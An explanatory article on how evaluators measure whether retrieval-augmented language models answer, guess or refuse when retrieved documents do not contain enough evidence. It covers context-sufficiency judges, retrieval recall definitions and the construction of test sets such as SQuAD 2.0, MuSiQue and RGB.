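# Measuring refusal and selective answering of language models when retrieved evidence is insufficient

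## What should a model do when the retrieved documents do not answer the question?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents, such as web pages or a company's internal files, and a language model uses them to answer a question. Sometimes the documents are on the right topic but do not answer the question. The model can then answer anyway, from what it learned in training or by guessing, or it can reply that the documents do not contain the answer. To judge that choice, an evaluator has to know what the documents contained as well as what the model replied.

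### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a language model to an index of Wikipedia, split into 21 million 100-word passages.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) discusses the example of how many food allergens US labels must declare. The answer has been nine since 2023, when sesame joined the list. The retriever, the component that searches, turns this question into a vector (a long list of numbers) and compares it with the vectors of all the stored passages. The system of Lewis and colleagues scores each passage by the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores, where k is a small number such as 5 or 10.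 The language model, called the reader, receives these passages, called the context, together with the question and writes the answer.

Suppose a model is asked how many allergens US food labels must declare. If the retrieved context includes Wikipedia's table of those allergens, the model can count the entries. If the context is instead five passages about the symptoms of peanut allergy and the history of food labels, all five are relevant but none gives the number. The evaluation framework in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is based on this difference. A context is sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer to the question, and insufficient otherwise.

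When the retrieved documents are insufficient, a model may still be able to answer from facts it learned in training. These facts are stored in its parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, and are called parametric knowledge. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, measured this knowledge by asking models questions without supplying any documents, a task they called closed-book question answering. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz-league questions, a model with 220 million parameters gave the expected answer 29.1% of the time, and one with 11 billion parameters 50.1% of the time. Newer models store far more knowledge, but two drawbacks that Roberts and colleagues noted still matter for RAG. Training does not guarantee that a model learns any particular fact, and a model can produce a realistic-looking answer when it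 has not learned the fact. Parametric knowledge also goes out of date, so a model whose training text ended before 2023 would probably give the number of allergens as eight.

Evaluators cannot tell from the final answer alone whether a model took it from the retrieved passages or from what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues found that, on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that can only copy answers from the passages would have scored zero. Evaluators therefore often run the same model twice, once with the retrieved passages and once closed-book, and compare the results.

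### Gold documents and retrieval recall

Evaluators also grade the retriever separately, using test sets whose builders have marked the documents relevant to each question, called its gold documents. For HotpotQA, a set of about 113,000 questions by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), crowdworkers saw two Wikipedia paragraphs at a time and wrote a question meant to need both. To answer a question like "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", a model needs one paragraph to identify the singer as Thom Yorke and the other to find his date of birth.

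Retrieval recall is the share of a question's gold documents that appear among the top k:

Recall@k = (gold documents among the top k) ÷ (all gold documents for the question)

With two gold documents, recall for a question can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, as *ORDER* (2026) states for its own test, and the test's overall recall is the average over all questions. If the retriever finds the Radiohead paragraph and misses the one about Yorke, recall is 0.5 and the date of birth is absent. If it finds only the paragraph about Yorke, recall is again 0.5, but the context may well be sufficient if this paragraph mentions the band. The average also hides how the retrieved paragraphs are spread across questions. Over 100 such questions, a mean recall of 0.5 could come from 50 questions with both paragraphs and 50 with neither, or from 100 questions with one paragraph each. A reader that needs both paragraphs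 could answer 50 questions from the documents in the first case and none in the second.

Papers do not use the name "recall" consistently. *CrossModalQA* (2026) follows the definition above and uses a separate measure, Hit@k, for whether the retriever found at least one gold item. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) calls this second measure Recall@k, and adds "completeness" for whether the retriever found every gold item. If the retriever finds one of the two paragraphs for the Radiohead question, recall as defined above is 0.5, the at-least-one measure is 1 and completeness is 0. A reported recall of 80% is therefore hard to interpret without the formula. Even a perfect score does not guarantee that the retrieved documents contain enough to answer the question, because, as Joren and colleagues point out, gold documents differ in how much information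 they contain about the answer.

### Six possible results

A model's response can be a correct answer, a wrong answer or a refusal, which here means declining to answer because the evidence does not support an answer. Joren and colleagues used a language model to compare each response with the reference answers and sort it into one of these three categories, labelled "correct", "hallucinate" and "abstain". The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also describes partial abstention, where a response states that the model cannot answer and then gives a guess. With only three labels, evaluators must count such a response as either a refusal or an answer, and their choice affects the refusal rate.

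Combining the three outcomes with the two kinds of context gives six cells. The table shows the results in each cell for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a deliberately difficult set of 115 questions whose contexts people had labelled. Joren and colleagues report percentages, which are converted to counts here.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient context (63 questions) | Good: 52 | Bad: 8 | Bad: 3 |
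| Insufficient context (52 questions) | Disputed: 12 | Bad: 8 | Good: 32 |

There is little disagreement about five of the cells. RAG is meant to produce correct answers from sufficient context, and a refusal when the context is insufficient spares the user a guess. Wrong answers are bad in both rows. In the upper row, the reader failed to use evidence that was in the context, so a better search would not obviously have helped. In the lower row, the search failed first, and the reader then answered when it should have declined. A refusal when the context is sufficient withholds an answer that the context supports.

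A single score hides most of this detail. GPT-4o answered 64 of 115 questions correctly, an accuracy of 56%, but that figure treats its 32 justified refusals the same as its 16 wrong answers. Counting refusals has a similar problem, because the total of 35 doesn't show how many were justified. With so few questions, changing one response moves a percentage within a row by nearly two points, so the counts are more useful for illustrating the method than for ranking the model.

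Researchers disagree about whether GPT-4o should have given the 12 correct answers it gave on insufficient contexts. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, want a reader model to abstain whenever the retrieved documents do not support an answer, whereas Joren and colleagues would ideally let it use parametric knowledge to supply what the documents lack. A correct answer may also be luck, because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, therefore train models to answer from memory when they reliably know the answer, and to refuse when neither memory nor documents contain it, even if a guess would have been correct.

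### Refusals on safety grounds

Language models also refuse requests because they are harmful or break a rule. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) distinguish "cannot" refusals, which result from missing information or ability, from "should not" refusals, which result from a judgement that the model ought not to comply. They found that earlier taxonomies and test sets had concentrated on "should not" refusals.

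A model may refuse because it does not know the answer or because giving it would be unsafe, and the two replies can look much the same. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of closely matched prompts around templates such as a request for someone's phone number. The model cannot know the number of a fictional person and should not give out the number of a real, private person. Each set also contained two harmless variants that a model should answer. The researchers subtracted a model's internal activations on the harmless variant from those on the refused one to get a "direction" for each type of refusal. In six models the two directions were strongly aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 would mean identical directions). A classifier trained to recognise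 safety refusals also classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63% of the safety cases correctly, not far above chance.

The overlap suggests that safety training could also make a model more likely to refuse for lack of knowledge, although the experiment did not test RAG. Its knowledge cases involved things that do not exist or that nobody could verify. Some studies detect refusals by matching phrases, which can confuse the two types, since a phrase such as "I can't help with that" fits both safety refusals and knowledge refusals. If a medical question comes with insufficient context and the model declines because the topic is sensitive, the phrase matcher counts a correct refusal. The model might have declined even if the context had contained the answer.

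### From fixed passages to retrieved ones

Tests of whether a system can recognise a missing answer are older than today's language models. In 2001 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) changed the rules of its annual question-answering competition, part of the TREC series. According to NIST's *Overview* of that year's competition, the document collection was no longer guaranteed to contain an answer to every question, and a system could return "NIL" if it found none. NIST lists 49 questions for which "NIL" was the correct response.

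Current work descends more directly from SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced in *Know What You Don't Know*. In the original SQuAD, a system received a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, and had to pick out the words that answered it. Every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could do well by selecting whatever looked most like one. For the new version, crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. Each question had to be on topic, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whale hunting. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, but shortly afterwards names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which a system could mistake for the answer.

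On these unanswerable questions, a refusal scored 1 and any other response scored 0. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried scored 66.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answers, while people scored 89.5. A program that refused every question would have scored 48.9, because about half of the test questions were unanswerable. When systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible but incorrect answer in the passage. In a sample of 100 questions labeled unanswerable, 7 turned out to have an answer.

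Several models had overtaken the human score on SQuAD 2.0 by January 2021, but recognizing unanswerable questions was harder when the questions came from people looking for information. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) compared SQuAD 2.0 with Natural Questions, where annotators had looked for the answer to a real query on a single Wikipedia page. About half of the queries had no answer on the page. A strong system of the time distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 94.1% accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, and a different system reached 82.5% on Natural Questions. Part of the difference is due to the amount of text, since a page in Natural Questions has 131 paragraphs on average and SQuAD 2.0 supplies one.

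The two sets also differ in why answers are missing. Many of the unanswerable queries that Asai and Choi examined were good questions paired with the wrong text, a category they call "retrieval miss". For example, one person asked when the second season of the TV series *This Is Us* came out on DVD. The annotators had the Wikipedia page for that season, which did not give the date (September 11, 2018), although it was available elsewhere. The label "unanswerable" therefore applied to the question as paired with that page, and a page that gave the date would have changed the label.

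These reading tests gave every system the same passage. HotpotQA included both a setting with fixed evidence and one that required search. In its "distractor" setting, every system receives the two gold paragraphs mixed with eight similar-looking ones, and in its "full wiki" setting, each system has to find the paragraphs itself. When systems do their own searching, two of them can get different evidence for the same question.

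Kochergin and Konovalov ran four retrievers on the same 858 conversational questions and had a language model judge whether the top five documents supported the core of the reference answer. The judge found no support in 386 of the contexts from the weakest retriever, a keyword search on the latest question alone, and in 42 of those from the strongest, which combined searches on expanded versions of the question with a vector search. A model that refuses a given question may therefore be right with one retriever and wrong with another. An "unanswerable" label fixed to the question, as in SQuAD 2.0, doesn't capture that difference, so the evaluator has to judge the context each system retrieved for each question.

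## How do evaluators decide whether a context is sufficient?

Because retrievers find different documents for the same question, an evaluator needs a rule that works for any question and any context. Joren and colleagues define a context C as sufficient for a question Q if and only if there is some answer A′ for which "A′ is a plausible answer to the question Q given the information in C".

The rule's only inputs are the question Q and the context C. The label doesn't depend on which model will read the context, so the same label applies to every model. The rule doesn't require a reference answer either, so an evaluator can apply it to questions nobody has answered yet. "Plausible" means that A′ is the right type of answer. For example, a question about someone's birthplace needs a location.

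A′ does not have to be true. Suppose the retriever returns a page from 2021 which says that US labels must declare eight major allergens. That context is sufficient, even though the number is now nine. Joren and colleagues accept this because a deployed system has no reference answers to consult, and because the reference answers in test sets are sometimes wrong. The drawback is that a model that repeats "eight" is counted as answering wrongly on sufficient context, just as if it had misread the page. When they examined such wrong answers, they found that one cause was a conflict between the source and the reference answer.

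### Relevance and entailment

Relevant passages can be insufficient, like those about peanut allergy above, and a context may need several passages to be sufficient. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, use the question "When was Parasite's director born?" One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another gives his birth year as 1969, so the two are sufficient only together. An evaluator can therefore grade relevance one passage at a time but has to judge sufficiency for the whole set, as *SURE-RAG* (2026) also argues.

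The gap between relevance and sufficiency can be large. *HYPER* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines multiple-choice medical questions, such as which disease causes severe anaemia at birth. A passage that links a disease to severe anaemia is relevant, but it is sufficient only if it also shows that the symptoms can be present at birth. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a language model judged that 70% of the contexts from a simple search gave no strong support for the correct answer.

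Entailment is a stricter test than sufficiency because it requires the context to support a particular answer A to Q. A context that entails the reference answer is sufficient, but a sufficient context may not entail the reference answer. For example, the 2021 allergen page supports "eight" when the reference answer is "nine". The same can happen when two people share a name and the context describes the wrong one.

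Some evaluators show the judge the reference answer. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), an audit of questions about Mexican financial regulation, checks whether the retrieved text supports every essential fact in a supplied answer, and records full, partial or no support. Kochergin and Konovalov also give their judges the reference answer. This suits an evaluator who will later grade responses against the same answers. However, any errors in those answers carry over into the labels, and the method cannot be used on live questions. Chang and colleagues tried a judge with and without the correct answer. Both versions ranked the search methods in the same order, but the judge without the answer gave credit for whichever option the context best supported, which was sometimes wrong.

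Evaluators can also work without an automatic judge. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) treats evidence as sufficient if it includes a complete set of the items that human annotators marked as settling the claim. This method avoids a judge model's mistakes but gives no credit for equally good evidence that the annotators never saw.

### Multi-hop questions, ambiguity and contradiction

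Multi-hop questions require combining several facts. Joren and colleagues allow a judge to combine facts from the context but not to invent the links between them. For example, if the context includes only the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York, it is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it also includes the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

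They also discuss two kinds of ambiguity. In one example, the question is "What sport does Mia play?", and the context mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. They call this context sufficient because it has an answer for either Mia. In the other, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context says that he lives in Paris. They call this insufficient because he might live in Paris, Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

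Although each context leaves two possible answers open, the two verdicts are compatible if an "answer" can be conditional, such as "basketball, if you mean the Mia from New York". The person asking about Mia knows which Mia they mean, and the context answers the question for either one, whereas no rewording of the question about Ali would reveal which Paris it is. The reply "Which Mia?" is sensible, but an evaluator who sorts every response into correct, wrong or refusal would probably record it as a mistaken refusal.

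The Ali example also shows that the formal definition is too weak on its own. "France" is a plausible answer if Ali lives in Paris, so the context would be sufficient under a literal reading. The text before the definition rules this out by requiring enough information for a "definitive" answer. Even then, the answer need not be certain. The train journey makes France only "almost certain", and this relies on a fact that is not in the context, that no train runs from Texas to France.

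It is unclear how much background knowledge of this kind a judge may use. One question in the study asks who originally voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context describes the game and says that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but does not say that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. The automatic judge labelled this context insufficient, although assuming this link seems no less reasonable than the assumption about the train.

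Joren and colleagues also say that a context can be insufficient because its information is contradictory. Their formal definition does not make such a context insufficient. If one page gives eight allergens and another gives nine, each number is a plausible answer. Their rule for ambiguous contexts does make it insufficient, because it requires a context with several plausible answers to also provide a way to tell them apart, such as the dates of the two pages. Adding a true document can therefore make a sufficient context insufficient. An undated page that gives eight allergens is sufficient alone, but not once an undated page that gives nine is added.

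Other evaluators use finer labels for conflict. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) includes a judge that scores the evidence on a scientific claim from 0 to 1. The judge gives the top score to papers that clearly support or clearly refute the claim, and an intermediate score to credible papers that disagree. *SURE-RAG* distinguishes evidence that refutes a proposed answer from missing evidence. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, refuting evidence can still be sufficient because it may support a different answer.

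### The automatic judge and its test

To label contexts in bulk, Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The model receives the question, the context and a date, which it needs to interpret phrases like "this year". It first lists the smaller questions it must answer, including any hidden assumptions in the original question and any arithmetic. It then answers them, writes an explanation and outputs 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient.

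The prompt contains one worked example, a question about the year when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. According to the context, the publisher was the British Railways Board, which operated from 1963 to 2001, so the label is 1. The prompt does not include the rules illustrated by the Mia and Ali examples, so the model has to handle ambiguity without them.

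For the test, people labelled 115 question-context pairs from four public test sets without looking at reference answers or model responses. The pairs were deliberately difficult, and many of the insufficient contexts mentioned the person or thing in the question. The researchers compared Gemini with FLAMe (a 24-billion-parameter model trained for grading), an entailment model, and a simple check for whether the reference answer appears in the context. The counts below can be calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

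| Judge | Uses reference answer | Correct labels (of 115) | Accuracy | Insufficient contexts labelled sufficient | Sufficient contexts labelled insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | No | 107 | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| FLAMe | No | 101 | 87.8% | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 100 | 87.0% | 7 | 8 |
| Entailment model | Yes | 95 | 82.6% | 3 | 17 |
| Answer-string match | Yes | 93 | 80.9% | 7 | 15 |

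These figures fit 62 sufficient and 53 insufficient contexts, one fewer sufficient context than in the results for GPT-4o above.

The entailment model made most of its errors by rejecting sufficient contexts, as expected of a stricter test. String matching can also reject sufficient contexts, because a context may word the answer differently or require the reader to count. For example, Wikipedia's table of allergens supports the answer "nine" even if the word doesn't appear in it. String matching can also accept insufficient contexts, because the answer string may appear without evidence that it answers the question. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), an author checked 200 contexts made of gold passages, all containing the answer string, and found 8 insufficient and 16 borderline.

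With only 115 items, the accuracy figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) for Gemini's 107 correct labels runs from about 87% to 96%, and FLAMe's runs from 81% to 93%. The difference between the two would be barely statistically significant at the usual threshold if Gemini's eight errors were all among FLAMe's fourteen, and far from significant if they erred on entirely different items. The error rate on insufficient contexts is even less certain, at 7.5% (4 errors in 53) with an interval from 3% to 18%.

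Small error rates matter more when one kind of context is rare. Suppose a strong retriever produces 1,000 contexts, of which 50 are insufficient. At the error rates in the table, Gemini would correctly label about 46 of those 50 as insufficient, but would also give that label to about 61 of the 950 sufficient ones. More than half of its "insufficient" labels would be wrong. A reader model that correctly answered one of those 61 questions from the documents would seem to have answered without enough evidence.

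### Evidence spread across chunks

FLAMe can read only a limited amount of text at once, so Joren and colleagues divided each context into chunks of 1,600 tokens (words or parts of words) and treated the whole context as sufficient if FLAMe accepted any one chunk. This works when a single chunk contains all the evidence, but it can fail when the evidence is split between chunks. For example, if the railway-safety context were longer, the publisher's name might be in one chunk and the board's dates in another. Neither chunk would answer the question by itself, so FLAMe should reject both, and the rule would then label a sufficient context insufficient.

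The rule can also wrongly accept a context when two pages contradict each other but fall into different chunks, because each chunk may look sufficient alone. Every additional chunk also increases the chance of a wrong acceptance. If FLAMe wrongly accepted 5% of insufficient chunks, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly accept a context of four such chunks about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴).

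In the 115-item test, FLAMe missed no more sufficient contexts than Gemini, but it accepted ten insufficient ones, compared with four for Gemini. This doesn't suggest that scattered evidence was FLAMe's main problem, though a set made up entirely of multi-hop questions would test that better. The entailment model also used the highest score from any chunk, so chunking may explain some of the 17 sufficient contexts it missed. Joren and colleagues later use FLAMe's labels, which are cheaper to produce, to help decide when a model should answer. The FLAMe prompt printed in their paper swaps the descriptions of "sufficient" and "insufficient", so it needs correcting before reuse.

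### Why did the judge reject so many MuSiQue contexts?

Joren and colleagues then applied the Gemini judge to 500 questions from the answerable part of MuSiQue, a test set of multi-hop questions. It labelled 277 of the contexts (55.4%) insufficient. They call this low share of sufficient contexts "perhaps surprising", because the contexts come with the dataset.

The dataset's construction makes the result even harder to accept. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) formed each question by chaining two to four simpler ones, each with its own supporting paragraph. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines a question whose answer is Sam Nujoma with a question about who succeeded him. Each context has 20 paragraphs, including the supporting paragraph for every step, and the rest are distractors. If the construction worked as intended, all 500 contexts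 were sufficient and the judge was wrong about 277 of them.

Truncation is unlikely to explain the rejections. Joren and colleagues cut contexts off at 6,000 tokens, but allowing 10,000 made almost no difference to the share of sufficient contexts. Mistakes in the dataset could explain some of the rejections, but probably not most. One of MuSiQue's authors checked 50 instances from a version that also contains unanswerable questions, and agreed with the answerability label in 45. In a separate test on 125 answerable questions, crowdworkers scored 78.0 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers and 93.9 for identifying the supporting paragraphs. They could hardly have scored so high if more than half of the contexts had lacked the answer.

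The judge's 93% accuracy on the 115-item test evidently does not carry over to MuSiQue. If its error rates were the same on both, only about 43% of the MuSiQue contexts would really be sufficient, by a rough calculation. If 90% are sufficient, the judge correctly labelled at most half of the sufficient ones, compared with 58 of 62 in the test.

The judge may have been too strict about small unstated links. One MuSiQue question asks when the people who captured Malakoff came to the region where Philipsburg is located. The answer, 1625, depends on treating the French who captured Malakoff and the French who came to the Caribbean as the same people. A judge told to look for hidden assumptions might well object to that one.

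The judge may also have mislabelled contexts that required long chains of reasoning. Joren and colleagues describe one context that the judge labelled insufficient but from which models answered correctly. The question was how many cyclists had won three major women's races in the same year, and answering it required cross-referencing lists of events and winners. If the lists were complete, the context was sufficient by their definition, however laborious the task. They also list errors by the judge as a separate category.

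Label errors affect how the readers' results can be interpreted. On the MuSiQue contexts that the judge labelled insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 49.5% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 61.4%. Joren and colleagues attribute most such correct answers to knowledge from training. But if many of these contexts were sufficient, the models could have found the answers there. The labels are somewhat informative, since both models answered 83.4% of the questions correctly on the contexts labelled sufficient. However, the judge and the reader can both fail on a difficult chain of reasoning, so some of the gap may reflect difficulty instead of missing evidence. This is a particular concern for Gemini, which was both judge and reader.

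### Judges in 2026

Chen and colleagues ran the same prompt on GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, using 74,841 questions with contexts from six datasets. They paired sufficient contexts with closely related insufficient ones and measured how often the model rated the sufficient one higher, counting ties as half. When each sufficient context has one insufficient partner, this score equals the model's average accuracy on the two kinds of context. Guessing scores 0.5. GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.784, ranging from 0.676 on invented news stories to 0.864 on questions about recent Wikipedia text.

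GPT-6 Luna scored 0.788 on MuSiQue. By the same measure, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 0.93 on the original 115 items, so the task is still not easy for a newer model. Some of GPT-6 Luna's apparent errors must come from the datasets' labels, which a human checker disputed in 5 of 50 MuSiQue cases. The score also does not show whether GPT-6 Luna rejects too many sufficient contexts, as Gemini seems to have done, or accepts too many insufficient ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model given the same prompt averaged 0.540, barely better than guessing.

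Chen and colleagues also built their own scorer, RINSE, which averaged 0.837. It combines three signals: whether the context covers each part of the question, whether any passage seems to offer an answer, and whether a small language model classifies several passages together as sufficient. RINSE gives a graded score, so it can rank two contexts that would both get a "yes" from GPT-6 Luna. Such ties occurred in 26 to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and probably explain part of RINSE's lead. To use RINSE to judge whether a context is sufficient, an evaluator would still have to choose a cutoff score.

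Studies that compare judges directly with people are smaller. *SkillPager* (2026) tested a judge that decides whether excerpts from an AI agent's instruction documents contain what a task requires. The judge ran three times on each case, and the majority label matched the human label in 79 of 96 cases (82%). Agreement was 85% when all three runs gave the same label and 79% when they did not.

Chang and colleagues had two team members label 60 contexts and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a context was useful, kappa was 0.93 between the two people and 0.73 between each person and the model judge. When the label also had to show whether a useful context completely settled the answer, kappa between each person and the model fell to 0.43–0.48.

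Kochergin and Konovalov ran a check similar to the MuSiQue one, in which two judges saw the reference answer and contexts made up of gold documents. One judge labelled 59 of the 858 contexts as giving no support and the other labelled 56, about 7% each. Both rates are far below the 55.4% on MuSiQue, but the questions were different and these judges could also answer "partial". The two judges agreed on 70% of all 4,290 contexts in the study, most of which came from real retrievers.

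A judge can also report what is missing. In *S2G-RAG*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this for questions such as "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?" If the documents name Chris Columbus but not his country of birth, the judge should label them insufficient and list his country of birth as missing. A person can check such a label more easily than a bare yes or no. The training labels came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, so the judge may have learned that model's mistakes.

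## How are test sets divided into sufficient and insufficient cases?

To measure refusals, an evaluator needs some questions with sufficient contexts and some with insufficient ones. The four common ways to get both are to run an ordinary search and label the results, remove the supporting passages from contexts, write questions that the document collection cannot answer, and damage a passage so that it no longer gives the answer.

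The table shows what a model might see under each method for the invented question "In what year did the ferry *Kestrel* start running to Skelder Island?" Each context is shortened to a sentence or two.

| Method | Text the model would see | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search that finds the evidence | The *Kestrel* entered service on the Skelder route in May 1987, replacing the *Petrel*. | Sufficient |
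| Ordinary search that misses it | The *Kestrel* carries 240 passengers. The crossing to Skelder takes 50 minutes. | Insufficient |
| Supporting passage replaced | The *Petrel* entered service on the Skelder route in June 1961. The *Kestrel* later replaced it. | Insufficient |
| Collection without the answer | Ferries leave for Skelder at 9:00 and 14:00. Passengers may bring bicycles. | Insufficient |
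| Supporting passage damaged | The *Kestrel* entered service on the Skelder route in May | Insufficient |

Some of the four insufficient contexts are harder to recognise than others. The timetable doesn't mention the *Kestrel*, but the passage about the *Petrel* gives a year that a model could easily mistake for the answer. A refusal rate therefore depends partly on how the evaluator made the insufficient cases.

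### Labelling contexts after an ordinary search

Joren and colleagues used the Gemini judge to label existing contexts as sufficient or insufficient. The contexts were for 452 questions from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers can change over time, and 500 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Only the HotpotQA contexts came from a real search, which returned five Wikipedia passages per question. The FreshQA contexts were the web pages that the dataset lists as support for each answer, and the MuSiQue contexts came with the dataset.

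It labelled 77.4% of the FreshQA contexts and 44.6% of the MuSiQue contexts sufficient. For HotpotQA, Joren and colleagues report 44% for the development set, from which they drew their sample. Their results for the sample itself are consistent with 231 sufficient contexts out of 500, or 46.2%. The sufficient shares were modestly lower with a limit of 2,000 tokens instead of 6,000, and effectively unchanged with 10,000.

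This method is realistic because the insufficient contexts contain the mistakes that a real retriever makes. The share of insufficient contexts also estimates how often the system would lack evidence, but only on similar questions. In HotpotQA's training set, for example, Joren and colleagues found that over 88% of contexts were sufficient, twice the share in the development set. A sample of 500 training questions would have contained at most about 60 insufficient cases, compared with 269 in the sample they used.

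The main weakness is that the sufficient and insufficient groups contain different questions. Evidence about an obscure ferry is harder to find than evidence about a famous ship, and a model is also less likely to have learned the answer in training. If the model refuses the question about the ferry, the cause may be the missing evidence or a tendency to refuse obscure questions whatever the documents contain.

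GPT-4o correctly answered 48.0% of the HotpotQA questions without any documents, so many of its correct answers on insufficient contexts may come from its training rather than the documents.

### Removing or replacing the supporting passages

An evaluator who wants more control can start with a question whose evidence is known and remove that evidence. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this with RGB, the test set in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They used ChatGPT to write questions and answers from recent news articles, checked the answers by hand, and dropped questions that were hard to research with a search engine. This left 600 base questions, half in English and half in Chinese. For each question, they collected web pages through Google, split them into chunks of up to 300 tokens, and sorted the text by whether it contained the answer.

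In the "negative rejection" part of RGB, the model receives five documents without the answer and is instructed to reply that they are insufficient. ChatGPT, the best of six models from 2023, did so for 45% of the English questions. On the base questions, where one of the five documents contained the answer, it answered 76% of the English questions correctly. Together, the results show that ChatGPT could often find the answer when it was there but frequently failed to report when it was missing.

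Sorting documents by whether they contain the answer can mislabel some of them. One RGB question asks who will direct the film *Irredeemable*, and the expected answer is Jeymes Samuel. A model answered "Adam McKay" because a document reported that the studio Fox had attached McKay, a writer-director, to the film. Chen, Lin and colleagues count this as a failure to refuse, since the document does not explicitly name McKay as its director. Under the definition of Joren and colleagues, a judge could reasonably call the document sufficient, and the model would then no longer be expected to refuse.

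Using recent news to keep models from answering from memory becomes less effective with time, because a model trained in 2026 has probably read about the events of 2022 and 2023. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *LIT-RAGBench* by inventing companies, products and people. Their test has 54 questions with sufficient contexts, written in Japanese and then translated into English. They made 54 insufficient cases by removing the supporting documents and leaving the irrelevant ones, many of which share keywords with the question. They also checked that a model could not answer the questions from its training alone.

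Invented names help because a model cannot have already learned the answer, such as when the *Kestrel* first sailed to Skelder. Rashtchian and Juan give a real example, asking which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. One context says it was CERN, a popular story that is probably untrue, and the other explains only what a 404 error means. Many models will have learned the story in training, so a model that answers "CERN" when given the second context may be repeating it.

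Removing documents without replacing them can introduce another clue. The contexts in LIT-RAGBench start with at least eight documents, and questions that combine sources use two or three of them as evidence. If the evaluator removes three of eight documents, the insufficient context is noticeably shorter than the sufficient one. A model trained on such data could learn to refuse when the context is short. If the evaluator removes every document, the model can refuse because there is no text, without judging whether a text answers the question. Results on empty contexts can still be useful, since real searches sometimes return nothing, but they should not be averaged with results on contexts that contain misleading passages.

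### How MuSiQue builds its contrast questions

MuSiQue uses a more careful version of the same method. Trivedi and colleagues paired each of their 24,814 answerable questions with an unanswerable version that has the same wording but a different context. Each question is a chain of simpler ones, and they chose one of these at random and ensured that its answer did not appear in any of the 20 paragraphs in the new context. For example, if the chosen step in "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" is identifying the first president, the new context does not mention Sam Nujoma, so a model cannot work out whose successor to look for.

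Both contexts have 20 paragraphs, so a model cannot tell them apart by length. Trivedi and colleagues searched for distractors using the steps of the question, with the intermediate answers removed, and took them from paragraphs that serve as evidence for other questions. The distractors therefore resemble the real evidence in topic and style. With random distractors, a model could have refused whenever nothing in the context matched the question.

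The filter used to select the simpler questions may have made the sufficient cases easier. It discarded any simple question that none of five trained models could answer even partly. This was meant to remove annotation errors, because a small error rate in single questions grows when several are chained together. But the filter would also discard valid questions with difficult evidence. A test built this way may therefore underestimate how often models refuse when the evidence is present but hard to interpret.

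Other filters made the questions harder instead. Trivedi and colleagues removed many questions that models could answer without reading the passage, or without first working out the previous step. Only 26.5% of the candidates for the last step of a chain passed. It therefore isn't clear whether the selection favours models overall. The problem would be more serious if an evaluator used one model to choose the questions and then tested the same model on them. That model would have an unusually low false refusal rate because the evaluator had already removed the questions it could not answer.

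### Writing questions that the collection cannot answer

The methods above fix the context, so they test only the reader. To test a complete system, including its search, an evaluator can keep the collection unchanged and write questions that its documents do not answer. For the ferry example, the collection might be a tourist office's web pages, and the question might come from a newspaper article about the *Kestrel*'s history. The search would return the timetable or something similar, and no improvement to the retriever would help it find the year.

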